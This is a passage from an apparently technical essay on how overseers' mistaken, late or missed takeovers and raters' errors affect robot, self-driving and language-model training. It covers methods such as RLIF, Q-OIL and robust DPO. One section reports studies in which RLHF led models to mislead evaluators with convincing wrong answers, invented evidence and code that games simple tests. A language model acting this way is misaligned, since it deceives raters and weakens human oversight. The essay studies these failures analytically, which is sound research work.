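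An overseer's experience also affects when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people, only five of them experts, watched identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience. The progress model could represent experienced people's greater patience with a larger *k*. But each recording contained a failure and participants could intervene only once, so the study doesn't measure how often experts and novices would interrupt a robot that was doing well.

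Fatigue has received less attention in these models, and Turan's simulation assumed its effect rather than measuring it. In the probit model, fatigue could raise the effort term *c*. The share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked fell from 17% to 5%, which corresponds to a rise in *c* of about 0.7 if nothing else changed. Tired people might instead stop noticing the danger, and so see less difference between their own choice and the agent's. Only a higher *c* would also reduce needless denials, but the Anthropic experiment didn't measure those.

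## What happens when robots and cars are trained on mistaken takeovers?

Engineers who train a system on human takeovers usually don't know which ones were justified. What the system learns from a mistaken takeover depends on how the training method turns takeovers into a training signal.

### Four ways to learn from a takeover

The most direct way to train on a takeover is to imitate the person's correction. Robots often learn by imitating human demonstrations, but a robot that makes a small error soon reaches situations that no demonstration covered, and makes more errors there. HG-DAgger, as Luo and colleagues describe it, fills these gaps by letting a person take over whenever the robot does badly. Engineers add the person's actions to the training data and retrain the policy to imitate them. The method assumes that the person acts almost as well as possible.

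Luo and colleagues developed RLIF, which penalises the behaviour that led to a takeover. The robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the robot's policy to earn as much reward as possible. The researchers give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

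Engineers can also treat the absence of a takeover as approval. Li and colleagues describe a method called Sirius, which gives separate weights to the original demonstrations, the robot's own behaviour, human corrections and the moments just before a correction. The robot therefore imitates much of what it did while nobody objected. Zhu and colleagues tested a related method, EIL, which learns a cost function that penalises situations just before a takeover and favours situations without one.

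The last approach is to treat the human's behaviour as preferred to the system's. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe several such methods for self-driving in *Learning from Mistakes*, including PPL and TakeAD. These methods train the car so that the human's choice becomes more likely relative to its own.

The table shows what each approach teaches when the overseer makes a mistake.

| Approach | Needless takeover | Missed failure | Late takeover |
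|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the correction | Imitate the human where the system was doing well | Nothing, because the case never enters the data | How to escape trouble, but not how to avoid it |
| Penalise what led to it | Avoid good behaviour | The failure costs nothing | Avoid the last step most strongly, although the mistake began earlier |
| Treat no takeover as approval | Good behaviour before the takeover was bad | Imitate the failure | The start of the mistake was good |
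| Prefer the human's behaviour | The human's choice beats good behaviour | Nothing, because there is no pair | A late rescue beats the mistake, with no early correction to compare |

Missed failures do the most direct damage when training treats the lack of a takeover as approval. They made up only 0.4% of the cases without a takeover in the first table, but failures tend to cluster. If 20 of the 40 missed failures happened at one kind of junction, and the car crossed such junctions 30 times without a takeover, two-thirds of the examples treated as approved there would be failures.

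### An impatient driver

Suppose a car sees a pedestrian walking towards a crossing and slows down, as it should. The driver is in a hurry, takes over and accelerates past before the pedestrian reaches the road. Nineteen other drivers in the same situation let the car slow down.

Under HG-DAgger, the new training data contain one example of accelerating past a pedestrian. The 19 patient drivers add no data because they didn't take over. The car can learn to slow down only from the original demonstrations.

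A preference method has the same problem. It pairs the driver's acceleration with the car's slowing and marks the acceleration as better, but it gets no pairs from the patient drivers, because they don't take over.

If inaction counts as approval, the 19 uneventful cases become examples of good driving and partly offset the mistake. How much they offset it depends on how heavily each kind of example is weighted. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained a sandwich-making robot with at least nine times the normal weight on human corrections. At nine times the weight, one impatient driver's takeover would count for almost half as much as the 19 uneventful cases combined.

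RLIF penalises the car's last moment of slowing before a takeover, but it also records the 19 cases out of 20 in which slowing led to no takeover. If the car tried driving on instead, and drivers took over more than once in 20 cases, slowing would still earn more reward.

RLIF trains a policy to minimise takeovers. As in the comparison of two systems, fewer takeovers mean fewer failures only if overseers' error rates don't depend on what the system does and *J* is above zero. Under those conditions, needless takeovers at random moments slow learning without changing its goal. Luo and colleagues' theory similarly requires *p* in their threshold rule to exceed 0.5, which makes *J* positive.

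Impatience breaks the condition because impatient drivers take over more often from a slow car than from a fast one. If enough drivers are impatient, a car trained on their takeovers would learn to drive faster.

### Penalties and bonuses

Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of takeovers matters by simulating overseers of different skill. The table gives their results for a simulated two-legged walker, where 100 is a reference expert's score. In the "informed" column, the overseer followed Luo and colleagues' threshold rule. For HG-DAgger, the table shows the better of the two versions they ran.

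| Overseer's own score | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |

The robots that copied the overseer performed about as well as the overseer. With informed timing, RLIF produced a good walker even when the overseer could hardly walk, because the overseer could still recognise bad walking. With random timing, RLIF lost this advantage. It probably still learned something because the robot's actions sometimes led to a penalty and the overseer's never did, which favours the overseer's behaviour. The pattern was weaker for a hopping robot, where RLIF with random timing scored 75 although the overseer scored about 15.

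A human operator also used RLIF to train a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded in every test.

*Q-OIL*, whose data on human takeovers appeared in the previous section, proposes rewarding the human's actions after a takeover, whereas RLIF penalises the robot's last action before it. The two methods are compatible because they label different steps. A robot can learn both to avoid getting stuck and, once stuck, to try what the human did to get free.

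In reinforcement learning, an action's value includes the rewards that follow it, so a bonus for corrections also raises the value of the mistakes before them. Suppose each corrected step earns a bonus of 0.1, a takeover lasts 20 steps, and a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay. The mistake just before the takeover then gains about 1.8, more than a reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the robot would learn to get into trouble and wait for help.

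Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics, which are networks that estimate value. The task critic learns only from the task's own reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, uses the formula

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + discount × task critic's value of the next step.

The last term contains no bonuses, so each bonus directly counts only for the step it was given for. In simulations, varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 barely changed success, but with a single critic, larger bonuses lowered it. Bonuses still have some effect on other steps, because a neural network also raises its estimates for situations that resemble the corrected ones.

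Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a task reward, such as a signal that the pen is in the bowl. This reward partly protects Q-OIL from needless takeovers, because the bonus only encourages the robot to try the human's action and the task reward shows whether that action helped. In the pedestrian example, this would work only if the reward included the risk to the pedestrian as well as the time saved. The bonus also matters less as takeovers become rarer, but it would never disappear if the overseer's false-alarm rate stayed steady.

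When the four people mentioned earlier supervised six training methods, Q-OIL had the highest success rate and RLIF failed to learn within the step limit. One plausible reason for RLIF's failure is that people took over in response to stalls, so the last action before a takeover was usually no worse than the others.

On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with copying never succeeded, even though it received 36 takeovers in training and Q-OIL received 17. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded seven times in ten and the other method three times in ten. The difference on the bottle task is too large to be luck in the test attempts, but each method was trained only once.

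### Training on 11,162 takeovers from production cars

Ren and colleagues assume that drivers sometimes take over needlessly or too late. Their data come from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that save the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. After removing faulty recordings, they had 11,162 segments. In the raw logs, about 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles.

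The driving model plans six seconds ahead, ten times a second, and proposes 32 paths each time. For every moment in the data, the researchers assemble 134 candidate paths:

- the model's 32 plans and three random variations of each
- the path that the car actually took, including any part driven by the human
- five copies of the recorded path that start the human's correction 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.

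Starting a correction earlier can send the car off the road, for example by making it turn before the corner. The model's own plans provide alternatives when that happens or when the car needed no correction.

A second network then scores the candidates. It learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path, but this training signal has only a tenth of its usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. In those six seconds, the network also learns to score the recorded path below the average of the alternatives. The researchers avoid labelling any unused plan as good, since nobody saw how it would have turned out.

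Finally, the researchers retrain the driving model to imitate the recorded paths, after replacing some of them with the best candidate. They replace a path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of training data, this changed 34% of the paths in that window.

The test used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs. The original model handled 416 of them (70.87%), a model that imitated the recordings directly handled 442 (75.30%), and the new method handled 479 (81.60%). Direct imitation did slightly worse than the original model when other cars cut in and when the car had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic. Those losses total only six scenes, so they are weak evidence that copying takeovers did harm.

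Moving the corrections earlier seems to matter. Success was about 75% with only the half-second shift and 81% with all five shifts. Replacing paths whenever a candidate scored higher, without the two limits, gave 79%. Using a scorer trained on pairs in which the recorded takeover path was always preferred gave 76%. The researchers report one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

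The 34% is the share of paths that Ren and colleagues replaced, but they don't measure how many takeovers were needless. A replacement may mean that the driver reacted late, and a path may stay unchanged because no candidate was clearly better.

The method may correct only part of the problem caused by the impatient driver. From just before the takeover, the recorded path consists of the car slowing and then the driver accelerating. The scorer learns to give this path a lower score, and if its training data includes enough good driving near pedestrians, it may choose the car's own plan to keep slowing, which would correct the error. But the recording after the takeover stays in the training data unchanged, so the model still learns from the driver's acceleration.

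The test would probably not reveal such a habit. A car passes if it produces valid paths and hits nothing, so one that hurried past a pedestrian without contact would pass. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Waymo addressed this problem in its replays by modelling how people react. Because every scene comes from a takeover log, the test doesn't show whether ordinary driving got better or worse.

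### Too early and too late

A takeover can be less useful for training if it comes too early. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six fixed takeover times in a simulated task where a robot had to open a drawer and grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. For each takeover time, the robot trained on the same number of actions from a simulated expert. It succeeded in 42% of tests when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. When the expert took over immediately, many of its actions went into opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

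Zhao and colleagues have the robot ask an expert for help, and they use the expert's first moves to adjust when it asks. The robot should have asked sooner if the expert begins by undoing its last movement, and it could have waited if it would have made the same moves as the expert.

Engineers could also use the second check to find some needless takeovers. A person who takes over and then does what the system was about to do has probably corrected nothing. The check would miss the impatient driver, whose action differs from the car's.

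Late takeovers are harmful too. Zhu and colleagues used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three datasets of equal size that differed in how long the simulated expert waited before taking over. With the longest delay, the robot's average reward was a fifth lower than with the shortest (3,343 versus 4,165), and its runs ended early about three times as often. These results are compatible with the drawer experiment because the most useful correction starts after the part the robot can do but before its mistakes accumulate.

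To make use of late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues ask overseers afterwards to rate how late they were on the 1-to-4 scale described earlier. Their method, LfDI, compares stretches of driving. If an overseer with a tolerance of 3 took over in one stretch, and an overseer with a tolerance of 1 let another stretch pass, the first must contain more error. If the tolerances were reversed, LfDI doesn't rank the two stretches, because the tolerant overseer might have ignored something serious. The policy learns what to avoid from a cost function based on these comparisons, even in situations where no human ever took control.

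The table shows how often cars in their driving simulator crashed or left the permitted road after training with human overseers.

| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the highway, cars trained with EIL were fast but failed every time. Zhu and colleagues think overseers let small errors grow before reacting, so EIL learned that the early stages of a mistake were safe. EIL's results on the other two tasks were close to HG-DAgger's or better, so treating inaction as approval isn't always so harmful. LfDI's advantage also depends on good information about delay. Its failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers replaced the overseers' own ratings with the tolerance they had asked overseers to adopt.

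Sa and colleagues use a simpler correction that requires no extra work from the operator. Their network monitors the sandwich robot and predicts when something is going wrong. For training, they assume each mistake began 1.5 seconds before the takeover. They leave out the 3.5 seconds before that, when it is unclear whether the robot was already failing, and label the remaining time without a takeover as good.

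Adding these labels to a smaller set of manual ones raised the network's average precision from 0.38 to 0.82. Average precision summarizes how accurate the alerts are across all thresholds. At the same false-alarm rate, the network raised the alarm before the operator took over in 95% of cases, up from 35%. The researchers also tried a two-second shift and found a similar advantage over manual labels alone, but they report no comparison with unshifted labels, so the benefit could come mostly from having more data.

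Sa and colleagues acknowledge that their test labels also came from takeovers. A network would therefore score well for predicting an operator's needless takeovers, and if it detected a failure the operator had missed, that would count as a false alarm. When they used the network's output to weight the robot's training data, the robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, up from 14 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

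Gao and colleagues handle the second before a takeover differently. Nobody knows what the expert would have done in that second, so they train the car on a verbal warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, and leave its movements unlabelled. The full method increased the average time to collision by 11.76% over an earlier model. But fixed rules triggered the takeovers and a program did the driving, so the experiment did not include takeovers by impatient or distracted humans.

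### Corrections that are themselves poor

Even a justified and timely takeover can be a bad training example. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose operator takes control through a motion-capture system and a virtual-reality headset. The operator's posture rarely matches the robot's exactly, so the operator often starts a takeover by hesitating, pulling the hand back and getting used to the robot's position. When the researchers trained the robot with HG-DAgger, it became hesitant and did worse than before on both test tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster.

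The researchers therefore divide each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. They place a large penalty at the end of adaptation, so that neither the robot's failure nor the operator's fumbling counts as progress. A critic estimates how well things can go from each situation, giving more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. For example, if a situation leads equally often to a smooth recovery worth −100 and a clumsy one worth −500, the ordinary average is −300. If outcomes better than the estimate get nine times the weight of worse ones, the estimate is −140. The robot learns to prefer actions that improve on this estimate.

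Over three rounds of takeovers and training, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. In a separate whiteboard test, success was 50% when the penalty was placed at the start of the takeover and 65% when it was placed after adaptation. Each placement was tried 20 times, so the difference was only three successes.

ValueFormer moves its label earlier to mark when the robot's mistake began, which is usually before the takeover. ROVE moves its label later because it marks when the human's help began to work, usually after the takeover.

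Copying successful corrections can also make a robot worse. Li and colleagues trained a robot only on takeovers that started from real failures and ended with the task complete, so their data contained no needless takeovers. The robot's recovery rate from new failures was 29.4 percentage points higher than with further training on ordinary demonstrations. But when it started the task normally, its success rate fell from 43.9% to 14.0%, partly because it had learned the slower movements of a person using a hand controller and often ran out of time. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations reduced the loss to 16.5 points, but the robot then recovered from failures somewhat less often. So if a robot gets worse after training on takeovers, the overseers weren't necessarily wrong to step in.

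### Failures that nobody stopped

None of these methods can recognise every kind of mistaken takeover, and most of them were designed for one problem.

| Method | Needless takeovers | Delay | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No | No | No |
| RLIF | If they are random | Partly, because penalties spread to earlier steps | No |
| Q-OIL | Partly, through the task reward | Not directly | If the task reward reveals them |
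| Ren and colleagues' method | Partly, by offering the car's own plans | Up to 2.5 seconds | No |
| LfDI | No | Yes, using overseers' ratings | Crashes only |
| ValueFormer | No | By a fixed shift | If people mark them by hand |
| ROVE | No | Allows for a slow start to the correction | If the task fails |

The methods that learn from missed failures all use information other than takeovers. Zhu and colleagues let the car drive without an overseer and automatically gave every crash the highest delay rating. Without these extra drives, LfDI's failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 50%. Q-OIL and ROVE can learn from a failed task even if nobody stepped in.

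This works only for failures that leave a visible result. A car that passes a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare completes its journey without a crash. If the driver doesn't react, RLIF gives that car the same reward as one that left plenty of room.

Training can make the problem worse by favouring policies whose failures overseers tend to miss. Suppose overseers catch 60% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones. A policy that fails obviously in 2% of cases causes justified takeovers in 1.2% of cases, while one that fails subtly in 5% causes them in 1%. If needless takeovers are equally common for both, RLIF will favour the second policy, even though it fails more than twice as often.

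## How do raters' mistakes affect the training of language models?

Companies that train chatbots on people's judgments have much the same problem as engineers who train robots on takeovers, because a rater can reject a good answer or accept a bad one. The two main training methods start with raters comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the one they think is better.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict the raters' choices. They usually assume that

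probability of choosing A over B = *S*(score of A − score of B),

where *S* is again the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It takes an answer's score to be β × log(its probability under the model in training ÷ its probability under the original model), where β is a constant that the engineers choose. For each comparison, training reduces

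loss = −log *S*(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer).

If β is 1 and a model has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, the implied chance that a rater would choose the first is 80%.

### Corrections from ordinary use

A rater comparing two answers has to pick one, even if both are bad. Feedback from ordinary users is closer to a takeover. A user can reject an answer with a thumbs-down, or replace it with their own version by editing it. A user who does neither may be satisfied or may have missed a mistake.

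When a user edits a model's text, engineers can train the model to imitate the edited version, train it to prefer that version to the original, or turn the edit into a reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) found that no single method was always best and that a combination worked best in the two domains it tested. None of these methods shows whether the user was fixing an error or changing "Hi" to "Dear" as a matter of taste.

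Training data can also come from users' follow-up messages. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), a language model extracts suggestions that bear on the original question and rewrites the first answer to follow them. If the user changes the subject or just expresses satisfaction, the model can return no suggestions, so thanks need not count as proof that the answer was right. But the model is simply prompted to follow the suggestion when it rewrites, so a user who objects to a correct date could create an incorrect training example.

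Such feedback can still be valuable. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that when a model received the user's critique, a larger share of its revisions improved the content rather than the style.

The software that labels the feedback can also make mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a "teacher" model wrote 6,506 user reactions of various kinds and then labelled them as approval, rejection or unclear. It labelled about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval. A polite complaint can therefore enter the training data as a missed failure even though the user noticed the mistake. Real users' reactions may be easier or harder to classify than these invented ones.

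### Random mistakes

Suppose raters reverse each choice with the same probability ε, whatever the two answers say. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, show that plain DPO then learns

learned preference = true preference + ε × (1 − 2 × true preference).

If ε is 20%, a true preference of 90% becomes 74%, and one of 60% becomes 56%. Every preference moves towards 50%, but if ε is below 50%, each stays on the same side and stronger preferences remain stronger. The model can still learn which answer people prefer, but it will favour that answer less strongly, because training weighs the reward against staying close to the original model. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found 20–40% of preferences to be wrong or ambiguous.

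Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the shrinkage by changing the loss:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as recorded − ε × loss with the two answers swapped] / (1 − 2ε).

Let *C* be the ordinary loss for the correct order and *W* the loss for the wrong order. Raters record the correct order with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, so the average robust loss is

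[(1 − ε) × ((1 − ε)*C* − ε*W*) + ε × ((1 − ε)*W* − ε*C*)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] × *C* / (1 − 2ε) = *C*.

The *W* terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The correction works only on average. When a rater has reversed a pair, the correction pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than plain DPO would, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

The correction also requires more data. The number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at an error rate ε of 10%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50%, the choices are random, so no amount of data helps.

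If an engineer guesses ε too low, training corrects only part of the shrinkage. With a true rate of 30% and a guess of 20%, training behaves as if raters reversed about 17% of their choices. Guessing too high exaggerates people's preferences. With a true rate of 20% and a guess of 30%, a preference of 70% becomes 80%, and one of 90% becomes 110%. No model can predict a preference above 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers.

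In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used an automatic scorer to define the true preferences between film reviews, then reversed 40% of the choices. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with the robust loss, which matched DPO trained on unreversed choices.

Nobody knew ε for real human choices between chatbot answers, so the researchers tried four values and got the best results with 10%. Training a Llama 2 model this way improved its win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO. Although 10% worked best, that doesn't mean the raters were wrong 10% of the time.

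### Unequal error rates

Liang and colleagues point out that plain pairs need only one flip rate, because swapping the positions of the two answers also swaps the label. Takeovers and thumbs-down marks need separate rates for misses and false alarms.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), derived a correction that uses both. Suppose a network learns to predict whether an answer is wrong. Its corrected loss is

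- after a rejection: [(1 − false-alarm rate) × loss if wrong − miss rate × loss if right] / *J*
- after an acceptance: [(1 − miss rate) × loss if right − false-alarm rate × loss if wrong] / *J*.

"Loss if wrong" is the loss the network would receive if the answer were certainly wrong. *J* is again Youden's *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. That sum must be less than 1.

Suppose a rater checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. With the error rates from the first table (a 40% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate), *J* is 0.58, which gives the following weights.

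| Rater's verdict | Number of answers | Weight on "wrong" | Weight on "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 258 | 1.690 | −0.690 |
| Accepted | 9,742 | −0.034 | 1.034 |

The rejections contribute 436 to the total weight on "wrong" and the acceptances subtract 336, leaving 100, the true number of wrong answers. The weights on "right" add up to 9,900. The correction doesn't show which rejections were needless, but it gives the network the correct totals on average. It does the same for any large group of similar answers if the rater's error rates are the same for that group.

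Without a correction, the network learns to predict the rater's verdict. By a formula in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025), the result is

predicted chance of rejection = false-alarm rate + *J* × chance that the answer is wrong.

This is the takeover-rate equation applied to one answer. If an answer has an 80% chance of being wrong, the network predicts a 48% chance that the rater will reject it, so a filter that blocks answers above 50% would let it through. Natarajan and colleagues' second method weights the two labels differently, which for this rater has the same effect as lowering the filter's threshold from 50% to 31%.

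Small mistakes in the assumed error rates can have a large effect when wrong answers are rare. If the engineer assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 2%, the weighted estimate is 268 wrong answers instead of 100. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck for such corrections and proposes a method that doesn't require them. Statisticians can also estimate each rater's reliability from disagreements between raters.

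### When training changes the raters' miss rate

These corrections assume that a rater's error rates are the same for every answer. But RLHF, like training on takeovers, can favour failures that people tend to miss. If a model learns to give convincing wrong answers instead of obviously wrong ones, the raters' miss rate rises even though they are as careful as before.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with two small language models. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other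 on general chatbot preferences.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts wrong before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All verdicts wrong after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming, a relative increase of about 60% in both tasks. The paper's headline figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are these increases in percentage points. Overall approval also rose, by 6 to 14 points, although the models' answers were hardly more accurate.

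The evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the programs written afterward. But the reading model's arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more believable, and the programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

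The programming result is partly due to the reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests of their own. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

A fixed correction also becomes inaccurate when the miss rate changes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong both before and after training, and raters always reject 10% of the right ones. If the miss rate rises from 41% to 65%, rejections fall from 296 to 200. An engineer who still assumes 41% would calculate that only about 200 answers are wrong and conclude that training had halved the errors. To avoid this, the engineer would have to measure the miss rate again after each round of training.

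*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported major bugs in Wen and colleagues' experiments that made the RLHF setup unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, Chandna and colleagues found no evidence for the original claims. In the full version of the critique, they call their own evidence partial but consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the original conclusions.

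The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. The argument that training favours errors raters miss doesn't depend on those experiments, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of a model's answers receiving the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In a test set called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This separate evidence fits the argument, but a rise in misleading language doesn't directly measure how many wrong answers raters accept.

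One possible remedy is to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, or basing feedback on an answer's simulated consequences rather than on first impressions. This could help with advice whose results are easy to foresee, but any mistakes in the simulation would also affect the feedback.

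### Predicting which choices are wrong

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a separate error rate for every comparison. Its method, FA-DPO, trains a small model to predict the probability that a rater reversed the choice. The prediction uses the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between their scores. If the estimated probability is 50%, the comparison has no effect on training. Above that, training can push the language model towards the answer that the rater rejected.

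The method trains the two models in turn. Language models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so Xu and colleagues use the early stage of training to teach the small model what a likely mistake looks like. In a test with 20% of choices reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with this warm-up and 77–85% without it.

The researchers compared methods by reversing choices in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and training a small language model on the result. The table shows how often the trained model ranked two answers correctly on clean test data.

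| Share of choices reversed | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At a noise level of 40%, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO, perhaps because it assumes a single error rate, which fits poorly when the mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of comparison. FA-DPO also outperformed the other methods on a larger Llama model, ranking 79% of pairs correctly at the same noise level, compared with 65% for DPO.

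The test favours FA-DPO, however, because the researchers selected which choices to reverse using a formula of the same general type as FA-DPO's. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the answers' lengths, but human mistakes may not follow a formula of this type. When no mistakes were added, FA-DPO ranked more pairs correctly than DPO, but judges preferred the two methods' written answers about equally often (66.9% and 67.0%).

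FA-DPO might also fail on the convincing errors that RLHF can encourage. A wrong answer can be fluent, have an ordinary length and score far above the other answer, so those features wouldn't reveal the error. The features can also be ambiguous. If raters consistently choose the longer answer, we can't tell from their choices alone whether length misleads them or they value the extra detail.

### When disagreement isn't error

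All of these corrections assume that each case has a true label. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether one exists depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about something, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. The table applies this distinction to four of Coyne's examples.

| Question | Raters' main role | How a rater can be wrong |
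|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | By getting the fact wrong |
| Are these song lyrics offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | By misreporting their own view or misjudging other people's |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgment | By misjudging what the designers want |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Authority | By recording a choice they didn't intend |

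For questions about offensiveness, disagreement between raters is part of the answer. If 70% of a community finds a phrase offensive, a robust loss with ε set to 20% would raise that to 83% and make the community look more united than it is. For questions of authority, a minority vote isn't a mistake either, just as a vote for a losing candidate isn't.

But paid raters don't have this authority just because a company hired them. Coyne argues that they need to be a random or representative group, and that the designers must agree to be bound by their decisions. In OpenAI's early work on RLHF, by contrast, the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. For those raters, there was a true label, which was whatever the researchers would have chosen.

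Unclear instructions can also make raters disagree. If a company asks whether an answer is "harmless", one rater may apply company policy and another a personal standard. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often agree so little. An engineer who put all of that disagreement into ε would be treating a fault in the question as rater error.

The objection applies to only part of most safety judgments. Whether a dose is dangerous or a command will delete a shared folder doesn't depend on who is asked, so raters can miss such dangers, and engineers can correct for those mistakes. Whether a chatbot should discuss a dangerous but legal hobby depends partly on what risks adults may take. Experts can estimate the risk, but their expertise doesn't determine how much is acceptable.

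Permission prompts for AI agents combine both kinds of judgment. Users have authority over their own files, so a considered refusal settles whether the agent may delete them. An approval settles less if the user didn't read the prompt or understand the command, because the user never decided on what the agent actually did. A user's approval also can't settle the matter for other people. For example, a driver may be happy for the car to pass close to cyclists, but has no right to accept that risk on the cyclists' behalf.

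Coyne recommends collecting and processing judgments separately for each quality designers want in a model. For safety, a company could ask one group whether an answer would cause harm and another whether the model should be allowed to give it. Engineers could then correct the first group's labels for missed failures and false alarms, and count the second group's as votes. This would cost more than collecting a single rating, and someone would still have to decide what the model does when the second group votes to allow an answer that the first considers harmful.

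## How can overseers' error rates be measured when some cases can be checked?

To account for overseers' mistakes in a failure rate or training label, engineers need to know the overseers' sensitivity and specificity. They can't get either from a takeover log, because it doesn't show which cases were failures. They have to check some cases against a reference standard, and how they choose them can distort the estimates as much as checking too few.

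### Four sources of checked cases

| Source | What it can measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Sensitivity, and specificity if the team plants harmless cases too | Planted cases may be easier than real ones, and may make overseers more alert |
| Random audit of cases without a takeover | The number of missed failures | A small audit finds few failures or none |
| Expert re-review | Precision if experts see only takeovers, and both error rates if they also see a random share of other cases | Experts disagree, and the overseer's decision may sway them |
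| Counterfactual replay | Precision | The answer depends on the simulation, and a replay that starts from takeovers can't find missed failures |

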